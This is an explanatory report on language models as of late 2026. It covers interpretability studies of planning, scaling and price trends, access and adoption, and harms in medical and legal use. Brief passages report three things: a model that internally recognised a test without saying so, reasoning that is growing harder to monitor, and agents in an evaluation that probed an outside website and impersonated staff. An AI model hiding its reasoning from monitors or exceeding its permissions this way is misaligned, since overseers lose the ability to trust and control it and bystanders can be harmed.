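Hanna and Ameisen's simplest test requires a model to plan only one word ahead. After "Someone who handles financial records is", a model that is going to write "accountant" has to write "an" first. They tested five models from Alibaba's Qwen-3 family, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. All five chose "a" correctly in over 80% of the cases that needed it. Only the largest did as well with "an", and the two smallest never chose it. Turning off the features for "accountant" and similar words made correct uses of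 "an" less likely, and strengthening them in failed cases helped a great deal. The 4- and 8-billion-parameter models also had such features but often activated too few of them.

Tests on rhyming couplets mostly found no evidence that the models plan toward a rhyme. The larger models found a rhyme more than half the time, and changing the rhyme features at the end of the first line made the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models switch to the new rhyme in about 40% of cases. The words in between also changed, but they led up to the new rhyme no better than the original words did. Near the end of the second line, these models mostly took the required sound from the first line. In a small minority of couplets, the researchers found features for a specific upcoming word, and these sometimes helped set up a short phrase such as "in the night".

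In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) tested 14 models from three families. They first trained a simple program, called a probe, to predict the upcoming rhyme from a model's internal numbers at the line break. The probe was more accurate in larger models. But a model might hold information about the rhyme at the line break without ever using it.

To check, Ma and Rui ran a model on two versions of a line, one ending in "fright" and one ending in "fear", and copied its internal numbers from the "fear" run into the "fright" run. If the model then rhymes with "fear", the copied numbers must have affected the choice of rhyme. In one successful case, the model continued the "fright" line with "and hoped that someone would appear." The table shows how often the rhyme switched when they copied the numbers from all layers at one position.

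| Model | Copied at the last word | Copied at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Of the 14 models, only Gemma-3-27B relied on information stored at the line break. The others stayed at 7% or below. Ma and Rui traced most of the effect in Gemma to five attention heads, the parts of an attention layer that determine which earlier tokens to use. Copying only the information those five heads carried from the last word changed the rhyme 57% of the time.

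Each figure comes from 100 attempts using only five pairs of lines, so the exact percentages are uncertain. The difference between Gemma-3-27B and the other models is too large for this uncertainty to explain. The cause is unknown, but it cannot be size alone, because Llama-3.1-70B is more than twice as large as Gemma-3-27B.

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, reached what sounds like the opposite conclusion. They describe implicit planning as universal in models with at least a billion parameters. When they changed models' internal numbers at the end of the first line, both the rhyme and the words leading up to it changed. Much of the conflict is about what counts as planning. Hanna and Ameisen also saw the words in between change, but they counted this as planning only if those words prepared for the new rhyme. According to Ma and Rui, the effect Maar and colleagues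 found was mostly at the last word of the line, where a model can look up the sound when the rhyme is due.

The experiments suggest that many models carry forward information that affects a later rhyme, but few open-weight models seem to pick a word in advance and build a line around it. This evidence covers only rhyming, in models much weaker than the best models of late 2026.

### How one-step training can reward preparation

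Next-token training can teach a network to compute information that it will need only for later tokens. In "The keys to the old cabinet are", computing at "keys" that the subject is plural does little to help predict "to", but it helps predict "are". When the model predicts "are", its attention layers can use what it computed at "keys", so the loss on "are" also trains that earlier computation.

Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, distinguish this effect, which they call pre-caching, from two others. In the first, training to predict the next token directly shapes the computation. In the second, a computation that is useful at one position also tends to run at others, where it may have no immediate use, because a transformer uses the same parameters at every position.

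Researchers measured the importance of pre-caching by blocking it. In one experiment, they trained tiny models on simple children's stories while preventing the loss on later tokens from affecting the computation at earlier ones. The average loss rose from 2.53 to 3.29, so the typical probability given to the correct token fell from about 8% to 4%. The blocked models still represented parts of speech and basic grammar about as well as the unblocked models, which suggests that simple syntax doesn't depend on pre-caching.

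Experiments with the board game Othello show how the objective influences what a network learns. Researchers trained a network only on lists of legal moves and found that they could read the state of the board from its internal numbers. Memorization could not easily explain this, because the games were random and rarely repeated. Later studies found that the network's record of the board was unreliable, especially when two different boards allowed the same next moves.

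Rofin and colleagues can explain both findings. Their own Othello network represented squares more accurately when those squares affected which moves were legal next. The direct training signal from the next move helped the network represent these squares and had no detectable effect on the others. Pre-caching and shared parameters still provided some training for squares that did not matter yet, so the network represented them better than chance.

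They also found evidence that not every sign of a future word reflects a plan. In Gemma 2 2B, another small Google model, the features that most affected later tokens were less useful than other features for guessing those tokens in advance. A probe can apparently guess a later word because information that helps predict the next word is also relevant to the words after it. Similarly, someone who hears "knife and" can guess that the conversation is about a meal, even if the speaker hasn't planned the next sentence.

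Training encourages pre-caching only while it can still reduce the loss on later tokens. In the path-star task, the lookup shortcut left almost no loss to reduce. Hanna and Ameisen suspect something similar happens in ordinary text. Under teacher forcing, a model that fails to choose "an" still receives the correct "an" before predicting "accountant". They think reinforcement learning may encourage more planning, because the model then has to continue from its own mistakes.

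### Predictable loss and unpredictable abilities

Companies can build these systems without understanding the learned computation because they can forecast the loss. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) points out that loss falls smoothly as developers increase model size, data and computation in the right proportions. This makes a large investment less risky, but it doesn't tell developers which abilities they will get.

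A model's ability at one task can jump while its average loss barely changes. Ganguli and colleagues' clearest example is three-digit addition with GPT-3. Every version with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of the sums right, while the 13-billion-parameter version got 8% right and the 175-billion-parameter version got 80%. The researchers compare this to the weather, which is harder to predict for a single day than as a seasonal average.

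These systems can also surprise people because nobody can try every possible input. The company behind AI Dungeon, a text-based fantasy game, had trained GPT-3 further on role-playing. Players found that the right prompts could get it to discuss anything, which gave them general access to GPT-3 through the game.

Later work supports the distinction but weakens the claim about sudden jumps. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI said it had predicted the model's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computation, and had also forecast the results on a set of coding problems. It could not predict every ability. Larger models had been doing worse on a test of judging past decisions fairly, but GPT-4 unexpectedly reversed the trend.

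Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many jumps in ability come from the way researchers score a task. For example, a sum counts as correct only if every digit is right. If the answer has three digits and errors are independent, overall accuracies of 1%, 8% and 80% correspond to 22%, 43% and 93% per digit. Per-digit accuracy rises much more steadily, so a researcher who tracked it would have had more warning.

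A model's loss helps predict an ability only if someone has thought of the ability and started measuring it. OpenAI could match its published losses to abilities only in retrospect, and reinforcement learning weakens the link between loss and ability. Even the loss is predictable only while the training method stays the same, because scaling laws describe the effect of enlarging a training run and don't predict when developers will find a better method.

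### The limits of interpretability in late 2026

Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a network, has not fully explained how these systems work, and two leading teams have changed their goals. Anthropic's team used to aim for a full understanding of the mechanisms in a network, but over the past year it has moved toward work that should help with safety within about 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Google DeepMind's team described a similar change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

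Researchers have struggled to give a complete account of a model's mechanisms, but they have had more success translating parts of its internal activity into ordinary language. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a model together. One copy turns a list of internal numbers into a written description, and the other tries to reconstruct the numbers from that description. In a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, this method revealed cases in which the model internally represented a situation as a test without mentioning this in its output.

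The training rewards accurate reconstruction, which does not guarantee that a description is true, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods. Anthropic now runs monitors based on such tools, but Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

The need for better tools is becoming more urgent because a model's written reasoning may reveal less than it used to. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. These findings weaken Xu and colleagues' hope that people will be able to read a model's plans because the model has to write them down.

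Some researchers are more optimistic. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that the field misread early evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neuron, one of a network's basic units. In a preliminary examination of Qwen3-32B, he and his colleagues at the start-up Goodfire estimated that about 90% of the neuron responses they looked at had one main job, 7% had two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remained unexplained. He presents this as a working hypothesis and notes that the percentages depend on what counts as one job.

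*Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes an article in *MIT Technology Review*, quotes two skeptics. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the nonprofit Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models.

Cammarata's and Hilton's figures are less contradictory than they look. Someone can know that a neuron responds to the *Titanic* without knowing how it combines with many thousands of others to produce a sentence, so even if Cammarata is right about individual neurons, most of the explanation would still be missing.

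### What an evaluator can infer from the objective

Knowing the training objective is most useful for deciding where to look for failures. McCoy and colleagues used it to predict models' bias toward common answers. Similar predictions are possible for other classes of failure, but finding the particular failures still requires testing.

| What training on text makes likely | What it leaves unknown |
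|---|---|
| Wrong answers about facts that rarely appear in the data | Which people or events a given model gets wrong |
| Lower accuracy on rare versions of common tasks | How large the drop is after post-training |
| Word-for-word storage of often-repeated passages | Which passages users can extract |
| Some obedience to instructions inside documents | Which wording works, and on which day's version |

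An evaluator of a legal assistant could therefore predict that obscure cases are riskier than famous ones and test more of the obscure ones. But the evaluator can't predict from the training objective whether the assistant will invent a ruling in the next case a lawyer asks about.

Understanding the training objective is a poor guide to what a model cannot do. Lindsey and colleagues knew exactly how next-token training works, but they did not expect a model to choose a rhyme in advance. No one could have predicted from the objective that Gemma-3-27B would rely on a rhyme stored at the line break and Llama-3.1-70B would not.

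## What changed when language models became easy and cheap to use?

A language model's abilities and failures affect people only when someone uses it, and before late 2022 few people knowingly did. OpenAI's launch of ChatGPT on November 30, 2022 comes close to a natural experiment, because access to the technology changed far more than its abilities. ChatGPT's makers told Heaven, in *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (*MIT Technology Review*, March 2023), that similar models had been on OpenAI's programming interface for almost a year and that the new product was mainly more accessible and usable. Inside the company it was a "research preview" of a technology that was already two years old. *ChatGPT is everywhere. Here's where it came from* (Heaven, 2023) reports that some estimates put it at 100 million users by January 2023.

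Problems appeared within days of ChatGPT's launch. On December 5, 2022, Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, banned answers written with ChatGPT. Its moderators said the answers were often wrong, looked like they might be good and were very easy to produce. In February 2023 the science-fiction magazine *Clarkesworld* stopped taking submissions after its editor, Neil Clarke, counted about 500 machine-written stories that month alongside about 700 ordinary ones. A programmer could have flooded either one with machine-written text in the summer of 2022, but this didn't happen until after ChatGPT launched.

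ChatGPT's launch is good evidence that access matters, but OpenAI had also changed the model. It trained ChatGPT on conversations in which human trainers wrote both the user's lines and the assistant's, which made it better at answering questions and following up on earlier ones. ChatGPT was also free, while the programming interface charged by the token, and the launch brought enormous publicity. Because these changes came together, we can't tell which part of access mattered most.

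### Skill

To get an answer from GPT-3 in 2021, a person needed a developer account, a way to pay and some practice at writing prompts that the model was likely to continue with the answer they wanted. Now they can type or speak an ordinary sentence. About 250 million people a week use ChatGPT by voice, according to ClawBeat's *OpenAI* (2026), a summary of an interview with Adam Fry, who leads the consumer product.

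When language models were harder and more expensive to use, most of their users had some idea of the technology's faults. Someone who has reworded a prompt ten times and watched the answer change each time has good reason to distrust it, but a new user who has seen one fluent reply may have no such reason. Easier use also removes an obstacle for people who intend harm, though how much that helps them depends on what they could already do with a search engine.

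The newest users may also get a less reliable product. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that over half of active users now mainly write in a language other than English, and that relative growth in use has been fastest in Africa and Asia. Uzbek, Kazakh and Burmese had the largest percentage increases in their share of users. Models have much less text to learn from in these languages than in English, and tokenizers handle them less well. The figures measure adoption, so they don't show how much accuracy these users lose.

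### Price

According to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, OpenAI told reporters in December 2026 that ChatGPT had over 1.2 billion weekly users and over 100 million paying ones, so roughly eleven in twelve use it for free.

For anyone who buys access in bulk, the price of a given level of performance has fallen quickly. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, a summary of an Epoch AI report, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest price of reaching a given benchmark score. Across five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games, that price fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, for example, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question. The price falls fastest just after a model first reaches a score,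 by about 75-fold a year, and the rate slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later.

Other ways of measuring give much smaller declines. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, tracked the posted prices of 3,208 models. The price of a given model, which is the measure statistical agencies would use, fell by only about 10% a year. Adjusted for quality, prices fell by about half. The price of a completed task stopped falling because reasoning models use more tokens per task, which offsets the lower price per token.

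Estimates of the rate of price decline are sensitive to how quality is measured. When Zhu left out benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data, the ranking of models hardly changed, but the estimated rate changed by two thirds. Earlier estimates also varied widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one study that found declines of 10- to 1,000-fold a year, and another that found 24.5-fold on one set of mathematics problems but 3.2-fold on a harder set.

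Roodman and Bye's figure suits a buyer who needs a fixed level of ability and will switch to whichever model provides it most cheaply. Zhu's per-task figure better fits a company that keeps moving to newer models for harder work. A commenter on Roodman and Bye's article notes that the full price of open-ended work includes retries and paying someone to check the result. Someone who sends a million messages and doesn't care whether they are accurate can skip the checking, so high-volume, low-quality uses benefit more from falling prices than careful ones do.

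Language models already cost little to use, and a falling price can lead many people to try an activity that nobody bothered with before. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, one of the strongest open-weight models, costs $2 per million tokens of input and $10 per million of output on the company's own service, half the price of Claude Opus 5.5. At that price, a 300-token e-mail written from 1,000 tokens of notes about the recipient costs half a cent if the model doesn't reason at length first, and a million of them cost $5,000. If one in 10,000 such e-mails brings in $30, each is worth 0.3 cents on average, so the sender loses money at today's price but would make money at half that price.

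### The number of users

The companies that run the main services count users differently. The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years* presents the companies' figures alongside estimates from the research firm Sensor Tower, which uses the same method for every app.

| Service | Company's own count | Sensor Tower, May 2026 (monthly) |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 1.2 billion weekly, September 2026 | 1.1 billion |
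| Meta AI | 1 billion monthly, May 2025 | Not given |
| Gemini | 900 million monthly, May 2026 | 662 million |
| Claude | None published | 245 million |
| Grok | 117 million monthly, March 2026 | Not given |

ChatGPT took about 44 months to reach a billion users, compared with 103 months for Facebook. Meta AI took 20, because Meta put it into WhatsApp and Instagram, where people could come across a language model without looking for one.

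These figures can count the same person more than once. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* cites a footnote in a 2025 study that OpenAI researchers co-wrote. According to the footnote, someone with two accounts can count twice, and so can someone who visits from two devices without logging in. Nobody outside the company has a reliable estimate of the overlap. Even if half the total were duplicates, 600 million people would be using one service every week.

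OpenAI has disclosed less about messages. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* reports about 2.5 billion a day in mid-2025, when ChatGPT had just over 700 million weekly users, or about 25 messages per user per week. Superlines' *Essential ChatGPT Statistics for 2026* still lists 2.5 billion as the latest official number. At the same rate per person, 1.2 billion users would send about 4.3 billion a day. The true figure may be higher, since OpenAI found that people send 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than at the start.

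At the 2025 volume of 2.5 billion messages a day, a failure that occurs once in a million messages would happen 2,500 times daily. Mistakes also become less independent when many people rely on the same system. A bad financial adviser misleads a few hundred clients, while other advisers make different mistakes. A popular chatbot can give the same wrong answer to everyone who asks the same question, and a friend asked for a second opinion may repeat that answer after using the same chatbot.

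Chatbots are also replacing search engines for some queries. OpenAI puts ChatGPT's "search-like" queries at about a fifth of Google's volume, though Southern (2026), in *Google's Search Volume Is About 5x ChatGPT's, OpenAI Says*, notes that this counts every question that sends ChatGPT to the web and that traffic data don't match that estimate. A search results page shows several sources together, so readers can see that they disagree, but a chatbot usually gives one answer, and readers have to open the links to find out whether it left something out.

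### Speed and volume

The volume of machine-written stories was a bigger problem for *Clarkesworld* than their quality. Clarke could recognize most of them, but someone still had to open each one. Writing a story used to take weeks and rejecting it took minutes, so a small staff could keep up with thousands of writers. Once writing also took minutes, the magazine had to do nearly as much work on each story as the person who submitted it.

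Language models can cause problems for any institution that relies on writing being slow. Courts, complaints departments and scientific journals have treated a long, careful document as a sign that someone cared enough to write it. They can respond with fees, limits on submissions or machine screening, but those measures also burden honest people, and screening adds another model that can make mistakes.

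The growth in output extends beyond text that people request one message at a time. ChatGPT's users make about 1.5 billion images a week, by Fry's count. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year. Raw computing power grew 2.6-fold, but Epoch AI's measure of agent capacity also accounts for the chips' memory and the communication between them. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports an upper estimate that nearly 2 billion agents could soon be running if they use cheap models. That is how many the hardware could support, and the actual number may stay far below it.

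### Permission to act

When a model only writes text, a person has to read the answer before anything happens. That person may be careless, but they have a chance to notice that the dose is too high or the bank account is wrong. An agent with permission to send, buy or delete acts without that check. If an assistant can only read a calendar, misreading a date produces a wrong answer, but if it can also cancel appointments, the same mistake can cancel a patient's appointment.

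People increasingly use chatbots to carry out tasks. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) finds that people are more than twice as likely at work as outside it to have ChatGPT produce something or carry out a task. Most of this is still editing, coding and analysis that a person can check before using it, so the figure overstates how much users let chatbots act independently.

An agent's permissions can also affect people who never agreed to use it. In October 2026, agents in an evaluation that involved the company Trajectory Labs probed Epoch AI's website for weaknesses and impersonated staff. They got no private data. Epoch AI had not set up the test and was affected only because its website was on the open internet.

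Permission is easier to control than most other parts of access. A company can't easily make a model 100 times less likely to misread an e-mail, but it can let the model draft replies and require a person to press "send". This review slows the work, and speed is often why the company wanted an agent.

### Whether anyone can withdraw access

A company can cut off users of a hosted model but not of an open-weight one. A hosted service that requires no login also has trouble keeping banned users out, because they can return through another browser. It therefore matters how long downloadable models take to match today's best hosted one, and that time depends on the test used to compare them.

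| Comparison | How far open-weight models trail |
|---|---|
| Best open-weight model on December 3, 2026 | 93 days |
| Average on a general index since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Hacking ability, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Public benchmarks (undated study) | 4 to 6 months |
| Private benchmarks (same study) | 8 to 10 months |

The first figure comes from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, in which Raschka (2026) looked up when a publicly available closed model had first matched the open model's score. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind Claude Fable 5.1 when its weights came out on November 4, and the gap then grew by a day each day. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind at its release. Raschka's lags for earlier flagships show no steady trend: 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 in early 2025 and 95 for Kimi K3 in 2026. Companies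 may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private.

Epoch AI calculated the four-month average and published the hacking estimate in *Open-weight models*. The last two rows come from *How far behind are open models?*, which used 17 benchmarks. Developers can tune a model to public tests, and some of the questions end up in training data, so the private tests are probably the better guide to performance on new problems. If so, rankings based on public tests make open-weight models look closer to the frontier than they are.

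On any of these measures, refusals and account bans on a hosted model keep a dangerous ability out of general circulation for months rather than years. In that time, a software company that learns of a flaw can fix it, and a health agency can prepare. But a hosted service's safeguards don't apply to someone else's downloadable model.

Some language models that anyone can download are too large to run on a typical home computer. *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Stored at four bits each, they take up 1.4 terabytes. A top gaming graphics card has 32 gigabytes of memory, so the parameters alone would fill 44 cards. Most people who want to use such a model have to rent computers or use a hosting company. Either supplier can turn a customer away, though the customer can then try a supplier in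 another country.

Smaller models can run on home computers, where nobody can monitor or stop their use. At four bits per parameter, Gemma-3-27B needs 13.5 gigabytes plus some working memory, which fits on one good graphics card. In 2025, Epoch AI found that the best open models of this size matched the leading models from a year or less earlier on several general tests. If that still holds, a home computer in December 2026 can run a model that scores about as well as the best ones of late 2025.

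### The fears about GPT-2

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2 but withheld the full version, which had 1.5 billion parameters and now looks weak. It feared that people would use the model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, and automate spam, phishing and abusive posts. It first released a version less than a tenth as large, then two bigger ones in May and August, and looked for signs of misuse between releases.

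In August 2019, two master's students at Brown University published their own copy of the full GPT-2 model, which they had trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. OpenAI released the original in November, and anyone has been able to download it since. The company said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", but also reported that readers found the model's text convincing and that extremists could adapt the model for propaganda.

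Most of the harms that OpenAI listed did not appear at any scale in 2019, even after the weights were public and free. Using GPT-2 took programming skill, and its text drifted off the subject within a few paragraphs, so a spammer gained little from it. Public weights alone had much less effect than the combination of a stronger model and an easy interface three years later. The limited harm in 2019 does not prove that the fears were silly, as some people claim, since a fake review leaves little evidence of how its author wrote it, and the caution delayed the full release by only nine months.

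The episode also shows that withholding a model soon becomes ineffective once others know how to build it. In 2024 Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, reproduced GPT-2 in a day for $672.

### Spread or ability?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that risk depends more on how a technology spreads and is used than on the technology itself. They distinguish between advances in AI methods, the products built on them, and adoption, in which people and organizations change how they work. They argue that only adoption has large effects on the world, and that it is slow. Factories, for example, took decades to reorganize around electric motors. Slow adoption gives companies and regulators time to learn from small failures, especially in fields such as medicine, where safety rules slow it further.

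They want more of the defense against misuse to happen where the text is used, with less reliance on the model's own refusals. When a model writes a polite e-mail asking someone to open an attachment, the text may be identical whether the user is an accountant or a thief, so the model has no basis for refusing only the thief. But an e-mail provider can see that the same account has sent the message to 50,000 strangers.

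The newsletter AI as Normal Technology cautions against treating an impressive demonstration as proof of a useful ability. It examined a project in which Google's agents built an operating system from scratch, and asked whether Google had fitted the software around the model too closely to that one task. It also noted that Google never defined what counted as human help.

The early history supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that AI's effects arrive gradually, as people and institutions adopt it. GPT-2 did little damage when it became public, and the models behind ChatGPT caused little trouble until people could use them easily. The adoption that followed fits their view less well, because people can use a chatbot without waiting for an institution to reorganize. A hospital may take years to approve a new system, but a doctor can open a chatbot on her phone today. When Narayanan and Kapoor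 wrote, they could reply that many people had tried these tools but used them for only a small share of their working hours. That reply is weaker now, because Epoch AI has since found that near-daily use has more than doubled.

Ability and access have grown together, which makes their effects hard to separate. Suppose that the number of users rises 12-fold and that each can now get twice as many harmful tasks done. The total number of harmful tasks done rises from a baseline of 1 to 24. If the growth in users is counted first, it adds 11 and the better model adds 12. If the better model is counted first, it adds 1 and the growth in users adds 22. Because the two effects multiply, wider access accounts for anything from about half of the increase to nearly all of it, and the data can't be used to determine the exact share.

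Better models attract more users, whose subscriptions pay for the next models. Similarweb estimates that Claude's mobile app grew from 9 million monthly users in August 2025 to 157 million a year later. Anthropic released several much stronger models in that time, so a rise in harm from Claude over the year could be due to wider use, stronger models or both.

A model's ability and people's access to it affect risks differently. A more accurate model gives fewer wrong answers to honest questions but is also more useful to fraudsters. Wider access increases both the number of wrong answers and the number of fraudsters using it. If a service makes half as many mistakes per message but handles four times as many messages, it makes twice as many mistakes in total.

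The best chance to separate the effect of a model's ability from the effect of easier access comes when a company replaces the model behind a chatbot. The model changes overnight, while the users, price and interface stay the same. The ChatGPT launch was the reverse, because it changed access much more than the model. Comparing complaints, account bans and reported injuries before and after a replacement would show the effect of ability more clearly than any trend over several years. The companies hold most of the records needed for this comparison.

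## What harm comes from ordinary use?

Companies rarely publish such comparisons, so the evidence on harm from ordinary use comes mainly from experiments with volunteers, lists of court decisions, sets of test questions and a few figures companies have chosen to release. An experiment can show what a chatbot caused, but usually in an invented situation. The lists and figures describe real events, but nobody knows how many people did the same thing without coming to harm.

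### Medical questions

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) is the best controlled study of the public using chatbots for medical decisions. The researchers gave 1,298 UK adults written descriptions of everyday medical problems and asked them to choose a course of action, from self-care at home to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions they had in mind. Three doctors had agreed on the right course of action for each of the ten cases, and four others had listed the relevant conditions. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use one of three chatbots or to a control group, whose members could use whatever they normally would at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's.

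The researchers also gave the models the full case descriptions directly. The table compares what the models did alone with what they mentioned in conversation with a participant.

| Model | Named a relevant condition alone | Mentioned one in conversation | Chose the right action alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

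The participants who used these models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high, so if the model users succeeded a third of the time, the control group succeeded about 47% of the time. About 43% of all answers about what to do next were right, with no detectable difference between the groups.

Participants often left out symptoms, and they had trouble picking out the models' correct suggestions. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. Sixteen began with an incomplete description, and the person added more symptoms later in only seven of those. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of the suggestions were right. Of the conditions that participants finally listed, 38.7% were right, which is barely better than picking from the model's suggestions at random.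 In one extreme case, two people described the symptoms of a brain hemorrhage in very similar words. One received advice from the model to lie down in a dark room, and the other received advice to get emergency care.

Although today's models have more medical knowledge than those tested in late 2024, a lack of knowledge was not the main problem, since Llama 3 named a relevant condition almost every time when it had the whole description. The participants were not ill, and someone in real pain might describe it more fully or more confusedly. When a language model played the patient in place of the participants, it named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, so a developer who tested only on simulated patients would have missed much of the failure.

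A chatbot that interviews the patient may lose less information. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) assigned 802 US adults either to a plain chatbot or to an assistant that gathered their background before a doctor's appointment and built a list of questions to ask. Both ran on the same model. Clinicians who did not know which was which rated the assistant's conversations significantly higher, as did the patients, and safety ratings were high in every group. This suggests that the design of the conversation matters as well as the model. The researchers work for Google and tested the assistant in Google's health app. Everyone in the study had a chatbot, so the study cannot show whether a chatbot is better than none.

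Many people use chatbots when deciding whether to get medical care. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a poll in which 32% of US adults had used a chatbot for health information in the past year. Of those, 41% said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a provider, which is about one in eight US adults. It also cites a test by Ramaswamy and colleagues in which ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health product, advised too little urgency in 51.6% of clear emergencies and too much in 64.8% of cases that people could manage at home. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) reports a replication with rewritten cases and argues that such rates depend on how the tester asks the question as well as on the model.

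Chatbots can give dangerous answers even when patients ask clear questions. In *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025), physicians judged 888 answers from four chatbots. Depending on the chatbot, they rated 5% to 13% of answers unsafe and 21.6% to 43.2% problematic in some way. Those models are now old, and the physicians did not rate the web pages patients might have found instead.

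### What a fair comparison would need

Bean and colleagues came close to comparing chatbots with search, and the chatbots did worse or no better. But *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* (2026) points out that Google and other search engines now put an AI summary above their results, so a control group using search today would partly be reading a language model's answers too. Ordinary search also has faults. *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship* reviews evidence that search results can put severe or unlikely conditions first and make readers more anxious.

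A fair test of chatbots' medical advice would take people with real symptoms who had not yet decided what to do and randomly assign them to a current chatbot, a search engine without AI summaries, or no help. Doctors who did not know which group each person was in would then judge whether that person had sought the right care, counting needless visits as well as missed emergencies. The group with no help matters because some people ask a chatbot at night or when they can't afford a doctor, and would otherwise guess.

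Such a test would be expensive and ethically awkward. If 1.0% of one group missed an emergency and 1.5% of another did, researchers would need about 7,700 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Bean and colleagues had 600 answers per group and used written cases because they did not want to put sick people at risk.

### Invented citations in court

Courts keep an unusually good record of false answers that people acted on, because judges who discover invented citations often write about them. Damien Charlotin, who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, maintains a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material, usually cases that do not exist. The database does not include hallucinations that went unnoticed.

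*Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that Charlotin's database of these hallucinations had 2,334 cases by late November 2026. There were 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third, and 117 in the fourth, which had more than five weeks left. Charlotin credits most of the decline to better models and tools. He started the database to find out whether hallucinations were a problem for courts, and has concluded that they are not a major one.

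The decline is less certain than it looks, because some decisions reach the database late. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) gave a total of 712 at the end of December 2025. By October 2026, *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cited 2,203 cases, of which 1,264 were from 2026. That leaves 939 from earlier years, so Charlotin must have added about a quarter of them after 2025 ended. The fall from the first quarter of 2026 to the third is only 19%, so late additions could remove much of it.

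Some evidence also counts against his explanation. *Commit or Abstain?* cites a test of eight generations of ChatGPT models in which the rate of invented citations did not fall consistently. GPT-5.1 did worse than the best GPT-4o release of mid-2024. Lawyers may instead have started checking citations or moved to tools that search legal databases. In an earlier evaluation, such tools still hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries, although some companies had marketed theirs as free of hallucinations. GPT-4 hallucinated on 43% in the same evaluation, according to *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025).

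Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, found that 885 of the 1,492 US cases listed in October involved a person without a lawyer and 587 involved a lawyer. Where courts made lawyers pay, the median sum was $3,000 and the largest was $110,204. Most of these penalties are modest, but clients and opponents also lose time, and in a few cases courts have set aside decisions. In April 2026 a Quebec court annulled an arbitrator's award because it relied on authorities that did not exist. The following month the Supreme Court of Georgia vacated a trial court's order in a case where Charlotin lists both the prosecutor and the judge as having used AI.

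The balance of benefit and harm is hardest to judge for people who represent themselves in court. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) cites courts that consider them the group with the most to gain from AI, since many can't afford any other help, but also the least able to spot a false case. They usually lack access to the commercial databases lawyers use to check citations. The database of faulty filings leaves out people AI helped, such as a tenant who wrote a sound defense with a chatbot and kept her home, so it can't show whether self-represented people are better or worse off overall.

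### Voting information

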